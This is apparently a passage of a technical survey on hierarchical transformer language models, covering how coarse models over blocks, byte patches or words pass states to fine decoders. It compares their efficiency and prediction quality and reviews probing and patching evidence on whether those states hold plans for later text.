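# Hierarchical transformers with a coarse model over blocks, patches or sentences

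## Background: two-level language models and what would count as a plan

Hierarchical transformers are language models that split text generation between two networks. A coarse model runs over long pieces of text, such as blocks of tokens, patches of bytes or whole sentences. A fine decoder, usually smaller, writes the individual tokens or bytes inside each piece. Engineers built most of these models to save computation. The coarse model passes its output to the fine decoder through a vector at a known place between the two networks. That vector could hold something like a plan for the text to come, or it could be a compressed record of the text so far that is only good enough to predict the next piece.

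### How the two levels fit together

Ordinary language models read text as tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (*PatchLens*, 2026). Byte-level models instead read raw bytes, which have only 256 possible values. Both kinds of model replace each token or byte with an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training, and then refine these vectors through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, self-attention lets a position take in information from other positions. Language models use causal attention, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The network uses the last layer's vector at each position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, and training adjusts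 the weights to reduce this loss.

Attention compares every position with every other, so its cost grows with the square of the sequence length. A two-level model makes the sequence shorter. It cuts the text into units, and an encoder turns each unit into one vector. The coarse model, itself a causal transformer, runs over these vectors. Its output at a boundary, the point where one unit ends and the next begins, is the coarse state, and the fine decoder writes the next unit from it. (Papers also call the coarse model the global model, block decoder, latent transformer, main network or concept model, and the fine decoder the local model or token decoder.)

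Write $u_1, \dots, u_N$ for the units and $h_i$ for the coarse state after unit $i$. The probability of the whole text is then

$$p(\text{text}) = \prod_{i=0}^{N-1} p(u_{i+1} \mid h_i),$$

and if unit $i+1$ consists of the tokens or bytes $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each factor is itself a product:

$$p(u_{i+1} \mid h_i) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, h_i).$$

The first unit has no units before it, so $h_0$ is a fixed starting vector. In LOCAL64, the byte-patch model in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026), this vector is all zeros.

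The chain rule of probability conditions each unit on all the preceding text, but the formula replaces that text with a single vector, $h_i$. The model can therefore predict the next unit only as well as the information in $h_i$ allows. Many designs loosen this limit with a bypass, which gives the fine decoder access to earlier text without going through the coarse state. In LOCAL64, for example, the fine decoder also attends to a sliding window of 64 bytes, which reaches back over earlier patches of four bytes each.

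The inner product is needed because a unit has too many possible values to predict in one step. A patch of $P$ bytes has $256^P$. Predicting the bytes independently would take little compute, but *MEGABYTE* (Yu, Simig and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model that assigns equal probability to "cat" and "dog" would then also have to give some probability to "cag" and "dot". A fine decoder that has already written "c" can rule out "cag".

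*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a word-level model that splits text at white space and keeps each space with the word before it. The sentence "The cat sat down." therefore becomes four units: "The ", "cat ", "sat " and "down." The encoder reads the bytes of "cat " with a special marker in front, and the vector at the marker becomes the unit's embedding. The coarse model combines this vector with the one for "The " and outputs a coarse state. The fine decoder predicts "s" from that state alone, then "a" from the state and the "s", and continues through "t" and the space until it predicts the marker that ends the word. The encoder then embeds the finished word, the coarse model runs one more step, and the fine decoder starts on "down." The coarse model processes four positions, while a plain byte-level transformer would process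 17, so its full table of attention scores has 16 entries instead of 289.

During training, the fine decoder receives the true next word as input, and the model generates no text of its own. The loss is the sum of the prediction errors over every character of every word. This sum equals the negative logarithm of the double product above.

### Where the design came from

The idea is older than the transformer. In the 1990s, researchers were already building recurrent networks that ran at several time scales, and later ones handled speech, music and conversation. Subramanian, Collobert and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to transformers in *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models*. Their top-down model averages token embeddings over windows, runs transformer layers on the averages, and then expands the result step by step to single tokens. They hoped the early layers would learn "high-level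 or coarse outlines" of the text and later layers would fill in the detail, which comes close to treating the coarse level as a plan. Their main results concern efficiency. One multi-scale variant with 30 layers used 23% less memory than a plain transformer with fewer than half as many layers, and predicted a corpus of books better.

*Hierarchical Transformers Are More Efficient Language Models* (Nawrot, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2021) introduced Hourglass, which merges every $k$ tokens into one vector in the middle layers and expands the sequence again before the output. This divides the compute for standard attention in those layers by $k^2$ and for their feed-forward parts by $k$. Because each merged vector helps to predict up to $k$ tokens, the model could see some of those tokens before predicting them. Hourglass therefore shifts the sequence by a further $k-1$ positions before merging,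 the smallest shift that prevents this. On enwik8, a benchmark of Wikipedia text, an Hourglass with 146 million parameters reached 0.98 bits per character, against 0.99 for a Transformer-XL with 277 million. Nawrot and colleagues too hoped that the middle layers would represent "words, entities, or even whole events".

Later models used different units. MEGABYTE used fixed patches of bytes, *Block Transformer* (Ho, Bae and colleagues, 2024) used fixed blocks of ordinary tokens, and Large Concept Models used whole sentences. By August 2026, *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) described the byte-level hierarchies as a viable alternative to models with a subword vocabulary.

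A coarse level may form without a built-in hierarchy. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports that plain byte transformers form summaries of local stretches of text on their own. When up to a quarter of a trained model's layers were restricted to those summaries, the model kept its performance on downstream tasks without further training. What is found in a coarse state might therefore not result from the two-level design, so a plain transformer is a useful control.

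### Compression and planning

On the compression account, a coarse state is a shortened record of past text, kept because it helps predict the next unit. On the plan account, the state also holds usable information about text beyond the next unit that is more abstract than exact wording, for example that an objection is coming or that the story will end at the station.

The two accounts are compatible, and some theory helps show how far. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the past that predicts the entire future as well as the full past does. In the theory of optimal prediction, the causal states described in *Computational Mechanics* are the smallest such summaries. A perfect summary only compresses the past, but it also contains everything that can be known from the past about text a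 hundred units ahead. A state trained to predict must keep whatever past information is relevant to its target, and some of that information, such as the topic, the language and who is speaking, is also relevant to distant text.

The loss on a coarse state is less demanding, though. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) separates sufficiency for the next token from sufficiency for the whole future, and the corresponding minimum for a coarse state is sufficiency for the next unit. A toy process from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, shows how a state can be sufficient for the next symbol but not for the whole future. The process emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose someone starts watching at an unknown point. Whether they see 0 then 1 or 1 then 0, the next symbol is equally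 likely to be 0 or 1. But the symbol after that is always 0 in the first case and is 0 only a quarter of the time in the second, so the two histories are interchangeable for predicting one symbol but not for predicting two.

Shai and colleagues found that a trained transformer can keep such distinctions. They used a harder process, two random bits followed by a third that depends on both, which has 36 distinct belief states. Distances between the network's internal vectors matched distances between the true belief states closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and differences in next-token prediction poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). This held only when the vectors from all layers were combined. The last layer alone did not show the structure, presumably because it only has to support predicting the next token. The loss also does not guarantee a full belief state at any single position. Teoh and colleagues point out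 that attention can look up earlier tokens when they become relevant, so the model does not have to summarize them beforehand.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why training might put information about distant text into a state. In pre-caching, the model computes features that later positions will need, even though they don't help the present prediction. With breadcrumbs, the features that serve the present prediction happen to serve later ones too. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position cannot shape the computation at earlier positions. On a synthetic task that rewards preparing values in advance, ordinary training reached an error of 0.003 in one typical setting, compared with 1.03 for myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero. On natural language,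 the gap between ordinary and myopic training was small for models the size of GPT-2, which favours breadcrumbs, but no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third route. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position tends to appear at others where it does nothing. The paper divides the training signal on an internal vector into exactly three parts: a direct part from next-token prediction, a pre-cached part that comes back through attention from later positions, and a shared part that arises because positions share weights.

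In a strict two-level model, with no bypass, this decomposition suggests that information about distant text is more likely to be in the coarse model's inner layers than in its final output, the coarse state. Only the fine decoder reads the coarse state, and only while it writes the next unit. Later positions in the coarse model attend to the inner layers at position $i$ and never to the final output there, so the pre-cached part of the signal reaches the inner layers but not the coarse state. The state can still contain information about distant text, as a breadcrumb, through shared weights, or as a leftover from the layers below. But an experiment that reads only the final output could miss a plan that exists one or two layers down.

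### Four tests

Four properties help to separate a plan from a record: horizon, abstraction, surplus and use.

Horizon is how far past the current boundary a coarse state carries information about unwritten text. Researchers usually measure it with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property of the text from a network's internal vectors. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) did this for ordinary tokens in GPT-J-6B, and could match the model's own later predictions from a single internal vector with more than 48% accuracy at some layers. The horizon depends heavily on the material. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), information about coming tokens fell off steadily in text generated from a formal grammar but stayed comparatively high in a path-finding task. For a coarse state, horizon has to be counted from the end of the next unit, because training already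 requires the state to predict that unit. For example, if a model uses eight-token blocks, a probe that predicts eight tokens ahead is not evidence of any horizon.

A state passes the abstraction test if what a probe reads from it about the coming text barely changes when the preceding text is paraphrased, but changes considerably when the meaning is altered and most of the words are kept. An experiment on an ordinary 3-billion-parameter Llama model illustrates abstract content, though it did not use paraphrases. *PARASCOPES* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) took the internal vectors at a paragraph break, mapped them linearly to a sentence embedding, and decoded that into text. The decoded text was at least in a related general domain to the real next paragraph in 76% of cases, and shared details with some supporting facts in 3%, so it usually reflected the topic but mostly lacked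 the particulars. Abstraction alone doesn't favour the plan account, because a good summary of the preceding text would also survive paraphrase.

The surplus test asks whether the state predicts more about later text than a baseline that reads only the recent text. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supply the formal version. Train one probe on the baseline $B$ alone and another on $B$ together with the state $h$, and take the difference in performance:

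$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

A coarse state is computed from the past text, so it can't contain information about the future that the text lacks, and it would add nothing to a baseline with the full text and unlimited computing power. The test measures how much the coarse model has already worked out in a form that a simple probe can use. The result therefore depends on the baseline, and a weak one makes the state look more informative than it is. Recent words are already strong evidence of what comes next. Subramanian and colleagues found that transformers predict only slightly worse when they see the last 8 or 16 tokens instead of 512. The paragraph experiment is weaker on this count because its baseline, a blank prompt, contains none of the earlier text. On a similarity scale, the decoded text scored 0.55 and text written from the blank prompt scored 0.20, which is good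 evidence of horizon, but the model scored 0.82 when it read all of the earlier text.

A state passes the use test if changing it changes later text in the expected direction. The standard tool is activation patching, which replaces an internal vector with one from another input and measures how the output changes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require a planning representation to cause a specific later word or concept and to make the words leading up to it fit. For example, a representation of "accountant" must cause the model to write "an" rather than "a" before it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn a similar idea into a procedure. Suppressing the representation must change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the target word, and remove the target word itself.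 By this standard, Gemma-2-2B found a rhyme for a couplet without planning it, because its features for the rhyme word had an effect only at the last step.

In a two-level model, every coarse state passes a trivial version of the use test. Swapping the state changes the next unit, and later units change because they follow different words. The compression account predicts both changes. One could control for this by forcing the fine decoder to write the original next unit and checking whether later text still changes. In the strict design it cannot, because the coarse state affects later text only through the wording of the next unit. A plan in the coarse state can therefore act only through that wording, as a plan to write "accountant" acts through the choice of "an". To look for any other influence, an experimenter has to patch the inner layers of the coarse model.

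A state can pass the horizon test and fail the use test, as rhyming couplets show. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave ordinary transformers a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and let them write the second, which might end in "night". At the line break, a probe could predict the rhyme word, on average eight tokens ahead. In general text, the same kind of probe did no better at that distance than guessing by word frequency. Ma and Rui then patched in the line-break vector from a couplet with a different rhyme. This had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Patching the vector at "fright" did redirect the rhyme, so those models were using the original word's vector as they wrote rather than the line-break vector. The line-break patch worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where it moved the second line to the new rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer. That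 figure comes from five pairs of prompts and has a wide margin, from 48% to 78%, but a second method, steering, led to the same conclusion for all three models.

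## Coarse models over fixed-size blocks

The simplest way to divide text into units is to make them all the same length. A model might start a new unit every four tokens or every eight bytes, even in the middle of a word. Among these models, the Block Transformer is especially useful for studying what a coarse state contains, because it follows the strict design, with no bypass.

### How the Block Transformer works

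The largest model that Ho and colleagues trained has 1.2 billion parameters outside its embedding tables, works with vectors of 2,048 numbers and uses blocks of four tokens. Suppose it has processed tokens 1 to 8 and is about to generate tokens 9 to 12.

1. The embedder looks up tokens 5 to 8 in a table of learned vectors. Each vector has 512 numbers, and the embedder puts the four end to end to make one vector of 2,048 numbers for the block.
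2. The coarse model, a stack of 12 transformer layers, takes this vector as its second position. It attends to the block before and outputs the coarse state.
3. A learned projection turns the coarse state into two prefix vectors, which fill the first two positions of the fine decoder's input.
4. The fine decoder, another 12 layers, predicts token 9 from the prefix vectors alone. It predicts token 10 from the prefix vectors and token 9, and continues in this way to token 12. It then starts the next block from a new coarse state, with no memory of this one.

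Training uses only the ordinary next-token loss, whose gradients reach the coarse model through the fine decoder. Ho and colleagues also tried losses that made the coarse model predict the next block's embedding directly, but these made the language model worse.

Replacing the lookup table with a small three-layer encoder slowed learning and gave about the same final loss. Passing the coarse state to the fine decoder as prefix vectors worked better than adding it to every token's input or letting the decoder read it through cross-attention. Longer prefixes helped further. Each extra prefix vector gives the fine decoder another position at which to process the state, and this adds little computation when the local sequence is only a few positions long.

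### The key-value cache

The Block Transformer is designed mainly to generate text faster, and the saving comes mostly from memory. In each attention layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. To write a new token, it compares the current query with the keys of all earlier positions and takes a weighted average of their values. With causal attention, the keys and values of earlier positions never change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again.

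The cache saves arithmetic, but the chip has to load all of it from memory at every step. In Llama 7B, an ordinary transformer that Ho and colleagues use as an example, each token takes up 512 kilobytes of cache. Sixteen sequences of 2,048 tokens therefore need 16 gigabytes, more than the 14 gigabytes that the model's weights take up. A chip can also do roughly 100 to 1,000 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to load one byte from memory. When a system generates many long texts at once, it spends most of its time loading the cache.

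For a text of 2,048 tokens, an ordinary layer caches 2,048 entries and performs $1 + 2 + \dots + 2048$ reads, or about 2.1 million. With blocks of four tokens, a layer of the coarse model caches 512 entries and runs only 512 times, so it performs $1 + 2 + \dots + 512$ reads, or about 131,000. Its cache is a quarter of the size, and it performs about a sixteenth as many reads.

A layer of the fine decoder needs to store only the current block. With text length $L$ and block length $L_B$, its cache shrinks by a factor of

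$$\frac{L}{L_B} = \frac{2048}{4} = 512.$$

Ho and colleagues give this factor as 256, which seems to be a slip. Their formula gives 512, and they use 512 when they compare their fine decoder with the 2,048-token attention window of another model, Mistral. If the two prefix vectors are also counted, the cache has six entries and the factor is about 341. The difference matters little, because a cache of four or six entries is negligible next to the coarse model's 512 entries.

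For a whole model, the coarse layers decide the total. Compare an ordinary transformer of 24 layers with a Block Transformer of the same width that has 12 coarse and 12 fine layers:

$$\frac{24 \times 2048}{12 \times 512 + 12 \times 6} \approx 7.9.$$

The measured memory per sequence during generation was 608 megabytes for one such model and 77 megabytes for the other, which is also a ratio of 7.9.

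The Block Transformer also needs less compute to process a long prompt. An ordinary transformer has to run every layer on every prompt token to fill its cache. The Block Transformer's coarse model runs on a quarter as many positions, and its fine decoder can skip all of the prompt except the latest block, because later tokens in the decoder don't attend to earlier blocks.

### Speed and what it costs

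Ho and colleagues trained ordinary transformers and Block Transformers on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of English text, with a context of 2,048 tokens. They then measured how many tokens per second each model could generate on one H100 GPU, running as many sequences at a time as fitted in memory. One setting had a 2,048-token prompt and a 128-token output, and the other reversed these lengths.

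| Model | Total parameters | Parameters outside embeddings | Training loss | Tokens per second, long prompt | Tokens per second, long output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160M | 85M | 2.476 | 2,300 | 6,200 |
| Ordinary | 410M | 302M | 2.224 | 800 | 2,100 |
| Block | 420M | 302M | 2.445 | 21,000 | 44,100 |
| Block | 1.0B | 805M | 2.268 | 19,800 | 42,500 |
| Block | 1.4B | 1.2B | 2.188 | 12,400 | 25,700 |

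The Block Transformer is clearly the weaker language model at equal size. The 420M version barely beats an ordinary 160M model. It needs between 1.0 and 1.4 billion parameters to match the ordinary 410M model, though at that size it is still 12 to 25 times as fast. The headline claim of 10 to 20 times the throughput at equal quality is based on this comparison. Ho and colleagues say the Block Transformer needs two or three times as many parameters, which fits the total counts. Excluding the embedding tables, it needs about 2.7 to 4 times as many.

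The speed-up also depends on large batches. With one sequence at a time, loading the weights takes longer than loading the cache, and the smaller Block Transformers are slightly slower than ordinary models. Training also takes more compute. The coarse half of the 1.2-billion-parameter model runs once per four tokens, but the fine half runs at every token. This amounts to about $0.6/4 + 0.6 = 0.75$ billion active parameters per token, 2.5 times as many as in the ordinary model it roughly matches. Training can be shortened by starting from an existing ordinary model, giving half of its layers to each level and continuing training. With 10% of the original training steps, this nearly matched the performance of a Block Transformer trained from scratch.

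The coarse state can carry distant detail. In a retrieval test, Block Transformers found a seven-digit number hidden in a long text about as well as ordinary models of equal loss. But on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage from its wider context, the 1.4B Block Transformer had a perplexity of 12.2, compared with 10.0 for the ordinary 410M model, even though its training loss was lower. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) This could mean that the coarse state loses some distant detail, but Ho and colleagues also trained their larger models without random padding, which prepares a model for prompts that do not fill their last block, and they found that leaving it out hurts LAMBADA in particular.

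### A block length of one

Part of the loss in quality might come from compressing earlier tokens into one vector, and part from updating that vector only every fourth token. An experiment with a block length of one helps to separate the two. Each token is then its own block, so the coarse model runs at every token, like the lower layers of an ordinary transformer. The only real difference is that the upper layers cannot attend to earlier tokens and receive information about them only through the single vector that the lower layers pass up.

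Ho and colleagues trained such a model, with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, on the full 300 billion tokens. It was twice as fast as an ordinary model of the same size, and they write that it reached an equivalent loss "after training on 70% of the tokens". This probably means that the fully trained block model matched the loss the ordinary model had reached at 70% of its training, because in their appendix they mention a remaining "minor difference in perplexity" between the two and treat matching the ordinary model as a goal not yet reached. The quoted phrase could also mean that the block model needed only 70% of the training to catch up with the ordinary model.

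On either reading, the bottleneck does little harm to next-token prediction. One vector can hold nearly everything the upper layers would otherwise have looked up in the earlier text for that task. This fits the compression account, but it is not evidence against the vector holding a plan.

The loss rose steadily with each doubling of the block length. Longer blocks both make the fine decoder use an older state and reduce the coarse model's computation per token.

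### Loss by position inside a block

Fixed-size blocks begin at arbitrary points in the text, so a token's position in its block is unrelated to how hard the token is to predict. An ordinary transformer should therefore have about the same average loss at all four positions. In the Block Transformer, the loss is typically high for the first token, lower in the middle and higher again towards the end.

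The first token is hard because the fine decoder has only the coarse state to work from. By the end of the block, it relies more on the few tokens it has just written and on a state that the coarse model computed several tokens ago. Ho and colleagues attribute the rise to missing global context in the coarse state.

They also varied how a fixed number of parameters was split between the two levels. A larger coarse model lowered the loss on the first token, and a larger fine decoder lowered it on the later ones. For blocks of four tokens, an equal split gave the lowest average loss at all three model sizes tested. A larger coarse model worked better for shorter blocks, and a larger fine decoder worked better for longer ones. These runs used only 8 billion training tokens and a different embedder from the main models, although the ranking of the variants was stable from early in training.

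The coarse model probably determines mostly how the next block begins, and the fine decoder does much of the prediction after that. If so, the coarse state would be useful for only a short way into the block it is trained to predict. The vocabulary tokens nearest to the coarse states also support this interpretation, since many of them match the last token read.

But the position results are weaker evidence against a plan than they look. Because the total is held constant, enlarging the coarse model always shrinks the fine decoder, so predictions of later tokens could get worse even if the coarse state had become more informative about them. The fourth token also depends on which three tokens the model generates before it, which no state computed at the block boundary can contain. A cleaner experiment would enlarge the coarse model without shrinking the fine decoder and check whether the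 loss on the fourth token falls.

Work on byte patches gives a better idea of how quickly a coarse state goes out of date. Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues (2026) call this problem patch lag in *Scratchpad Patching*. They trained models with about 2 billion parameters on roughly 400 billion bytes, and let some of them recompute the coarse state in the middle of a patch whenever a small predictor was unsure of the next byte. The coarse model then runs on the part of the patch read so far, and the fine decoder uses the new state until the next update. Later patches never attend to these temporary states, so the states add nothing to the stored cache.

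With fixed patches of 16 bytes, the updates raised average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks from 48.0% to 54.2%, level with the 54.1% of a plain byte-level model. The fine decoder in these models already receives vectors for the individual bytes of the current patch, so the updates add the large model's processing of those bytes. They require extra computation, which explains some of the improvement, but at equal computation models with updates still matched or beat models without them for three of the four ways of cutting text that Zheng and colleagues tested.

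The start of a block is a separate problem because the fine decoder no longer has the exact last token of the previous block. *TurboMamba* (Zhang, 2026) gave the decoder that token directly, along with a small correction to the output scores and a memory of how often recent tokens had occurred. Together, these additions lowered a two-level model's loss from 5.366 to 4.941 nats per token. Zhang didn't test them separately, so it is unknown how much the boundary token contributed. Adding a cache of recent tokens to an ordinary transformer also lowered its loss, from 5.290 to 5.001, so much of the gain might have come from the token memory. All the models had 3 million parameters and trained for at most three minutes, so these results don't establish how larger models behave.

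### MEGABYTE and the size of the two levels

MEGABYTE, the byte-level predecessor of the Block Transformer, has almost the same structure but a very different balance of model sizes, with a coarse model several times larger than its fine decoder. Yu and colleagues argue that a small network is enough for most bytes because they are easy to predict, like the rest of a word after its first few letters.

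Their case for a large coarse model rests on cost. For a text of $T$ bytes in patches of $P$, attention costs about

$$\frac{T^2}{P^2} + TP,$$

where the first term is for the coarse model and the second for the fine decoder. Setting $P$ near $T^{1/3}$ makes the total grow as $T^{4/3}$ instead of $T^2$. With 8,192 bytes and patches of eight, this is about 1.1 million comparisons instead of 67 million.

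In large models, however, attention is a small part of the bill. It accounts for only 1.4% of the arithmetic in GPT-3, and most of the rest goes to feed-forward layers. With $m_g$ parameters in the coarse model and $m_l$ in the fine decoder, a pass over the text takes roughly

$$2T\left(\frac{m_g}{P} + m_l\right)$$

operations. A parameter in the coarse model therefore costs only $1/P$ as much as one in the fine decoder, and a fixed amount of computation pays for a much larger coarse model.

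Yu and colleagues compared three splits on PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919, using the same amount of computation and data for each. They measured the results in bits per byte, the average prediction loss per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Coarse model | Fine decoder | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 350M | 290M | 1.014 |
| 760M | 262M | 1.002 |
| 1.3B | 218M | 0.991 |

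The most uneven split performed best and generated 8,192 bytes in 93 seconds. An ordinary byte-level transformer with 350 million parameters took 132 seconds and predicted the text less well. That baseline had a context of 1,024 bytes, compared with MEGABYTE's 8,192, so MEGABYTE may have predicted better partly because it read more text.

Ho and colleagues seem to contradict this with their equal split, but they held the number of parameters constant, while Yu and colleagues held the amount of computation constant. With 302 million parameters and blocks of four tokens, an equal split uses about $151/4 + 151 \approx 189$ million parameters per token. A six-to-one split, the ratio that Ho and colleagues take from MEGABYTE, uses about $259/4 + 43 \approx 108$ million. The equal split therefore uses 1.75 times the computation, which probably explains some of its better loss. Ho and colleagues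 note that a larger coarse model can save a lot of computation for a small loss in quality. They prefer a large fine decoder because its tiny cache makes it efficient during generation. Their design was more than 1.5 times as fast as the version of MEGABYTE they rebuilt for tokens.

The units also differ. Four tokens can span several words, so choosing them involves more than finishing a word that has already begun. A small fine decoder may well be enough for bytes but too weak for tokens. The ratio affects what one might expect to find in the coarse state, although neither ratio measures what is there. A fine decoder with only a few layers can compute little, so training has to move more of the prediction into the coarse state.

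MEGABYTE needs both its coarse model and its fine decoder. On scientific papers, the full model reached 0.687 bits per byte, compared with 1.263 without the fine decoder and 1.373 without the coarse model. An optional bypass lets the fine decoder attend to the end of the previous patch, but removing it did no harm on these papers, with a score of 0.678.

The loss rises towards the end of a patch in MEGABYTE as well. To reduce this problem, Yu and colleagues ran the model twice, shifting the patches by half a patch in the second run. They kept only the predictions from the first half of each patch. This doubled the computation and lowered the loss on PG-19 from 0.908 to 0.893 bits per byte. The model was the same, so the improvement came entirely from making predictions closer to the start of a patch.

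### More than two levels

The same construction works with more levels. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (Egli, Manica and Born, 2025) allows any number, with each level adding its output to the inputs of the level below. In one of its three-level models, the top level covers 8,192 units of 128 bytes, the middle level divides each unit into 16 patches of eight bytes, and the bottom level generates the bytes. This model can process more than a million bytes at once. A similar model with 350 million parameters could train on sequences of 5 million bytes on a single GPU.

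The main benefit is lower memory use. Training on a batch of two 8,192-byte sequences took 30.5 gigabytes with a flat transformer, 19.6 with a two-level one and 15.9 with a three-level one. Any level can also use a different kind of network. Egli and colleagues replaced the top transformer with Mamba, a recurrent network that carries the past in a fixed-size state. In two-level models with contexts of about 98,000 bytes, this lowered the loss on PG-19 from 1.370 to 1.240 bits per byte. Using Mamba at both levels lowered it to 1.164, but made part of the training step four times slower.

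Adding levels did not improve these models' predictions. The three-level versions with million-byte contexts scored about 2.09 bits per byte, far worse than the two-level ones, although the context lengths differ too much for a fair comparison. Flat models beat hierarchical ones whenever the sequence fitted in memory. In these experiments, the extra levels let more text fit in memory, but there was no sign that they captured higher-level structure.

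Both the byte models and Llama 2 gained little on PG-19 from more than about 4,000 bytes of earlier text. The next-byte loss therefore does little to train these coarse states to track where a book is going.

### A matched comparison with ordinary tokens

When two-level and ordinary models are compared, they usually differ in several ways at once, such as size, training data and context length. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (November 2026) has the closest match so far. It compares LOCAL64, which has four-byte patches and a 64-byte bypass, to a twin that reads ordinary tokens. The twin's vocabulary has 8,000 entries and comes from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a method that starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair.

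Both models have the same 26-layer transformer stack, with 327 million parameters. They trained on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order, with the same learning-rate schedule per byte. The twin's tokens average 3.4 bytes, so the two stacks also run over sequences of similar length. The main difference is that the twin picks the next token from its vocabulary in one step, whereas LOCAL64 passes its coarse state to a two-layer fine decoder, which writes four bytes one at a time. Including this decoder and its patch encoder, LOCAL64 has 351 million parameters in total, compared with 336 million for the twin.

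The BPE twin predicted text better than LOCAL64, scoring 0.916 bits per byte overall against 0.963, a gap of 5.2%. The gap was 4.9% on ordinary text, 6.1% on mathematics and 9.3% on code. It had been more than twice as wide after 2 billion bytes of training, but was narrowing more slowly by the end.

The result on code depends on the evaluation protocol. The twin trained on sequences of 512 tokens, and its vocabulary compresses code poorly, so 512 tokens cover only about 900 bytes of code. LOCAL64 trained on sequences of 2,048 bytes. The comparison comes out differently depending on how much earlier code each model may read:

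| Protocol | Context for LOCAL64 | Context for BPE twin | Result on code, in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bytes and same context | 900 bytes | 900 bytes | BPE better by 0.056 |
| Shared upper limits | 1,630 bytes | 900 bytes | Tie |
| Each model's own full context | 1,866 bytes | 900 bytes | LOCAL64 better by 0.024 |
| Fixed windows of 2,048 bytes | up to 2,048 bytes | up to 2,048 bytes | LOCAL64 better by 0.174 |

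The last row is misleading because the twin runs far beyond its training length there, which raises its loss on code from 0.600 to 0.843. The first row gives both models equal context, which is the study's main protocol and the better way to compare how well the models use context. But it also limits LOCAL64 to less than half of the context it trained with. Someone choosing between these exact two models for code might reasonably prefer the third row, although training the twin on longer sequences could remove LOCAL64's advantage there.

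Results on other tasks were mixed. After equal fine-tuning, LOCAL64 was better at handling individual characters, such as counting or reversing them (53.7% correct against 40.0%). The twin was better at recalling facts (16.5% against 7.0%) and at some multiple-choice questions. The two models tied on several other tests.

The 5.2% figure comes from a single training run per model, and the two models started with differently scaled embeddings, which might explain part of the gap. Bits per byte is also not a neutral measure. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show this with untrained models that treat every vocabulary item as equally likely. For a vocabulary of $V$ items, such a model scores

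$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \log_2 V.$$

A byte model has a vocabulary of 256 and one token per byte, so it scores 8. The twin has a vocabulary of 8,000 and its tokens average 3.4 bytes, so it scores about 3.8. The twin has this large advantage before either model has learned anything, because its vocabulary rules out most strings of bytes. It is unknown how much of the advantage remains after training.

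Schaeffer and Koyejo also examined 85 trained models with different tokenizers and found only weak correlations between bits per byte and scores on four benchmarks. Bits per byte is still a valid way to compare how well two systems predict the same text. The twin did better on this measure, but the 5.2% gap does not mean it is more capable by the same amount.

Benchmark accuracy avoids the problem with bits per byte, and the results at a larger scale are similar. Among the 2-billion-parameter models of Zheng and colleagues, fixed four-byte patches averaged 52.9% on the multiple-choice tests, compared with 55.9% for an ordinary token model. Adding updates inside the patch raised the four-byte design to 56.2%. The updates also removed most of the difference between fixed patches and more elaborate ways of placing boundaries, so fixed patches may be weak more because the coarse model runs so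 rarely than because of where they cut the text.

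## Coarse models over variable-length units

Some parts of a text are much harder to predict than others. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, give the example "Who composed the Magic Flute?" The first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but after "M" the rest of "Mozart" is easy. Fixed blocks don't adjust to this difference. Models with variable-length units are designed to run the coarse model just before the hard parts and leave the easy parts to the fine decoder.

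Any rule for placing boundaries has to work while the model is generating text, so it can't depend on what comes later. Pagnoni and colleagues call a rule incremental if it divides the start of a text the same way regardless of what follows.

Most of these models are autoregressive U-Nets. An encoder of a few layers computes a vector for every byte, and the coarse model runs only on the byte positions that the boundary rule selects. The network then copies each coarse state to all byte positions up to the next boundary and adds it to the encoder's own vector for each byte. The fine decoder predicts the next bytes from these sums, so the encoder's vectors reach it without passing through the coarse model.

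### Spaces and existing tokens

The simplest variable-length unit is roughly a word. *SpaceByte* (Slagle, 2024) adds larger layers to the middle of a byte-level transformer and runs them only after "space-like" bytes, which are all bytes except Latin letters, digits and UTF-8 continuation bytes (the second and later bytes of a multi-byte character). Each unit must contain at least one byte that is not space-like, so a space after a comma doesn't become a separate unit.

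Slagle's rule works less well for Chinese, which has no spaces between words. The first byte of every Chinese character counts as space-like, and a character takes up three bytes, so the units are about one character long. There is also no way to choose the average unit length with this rule.

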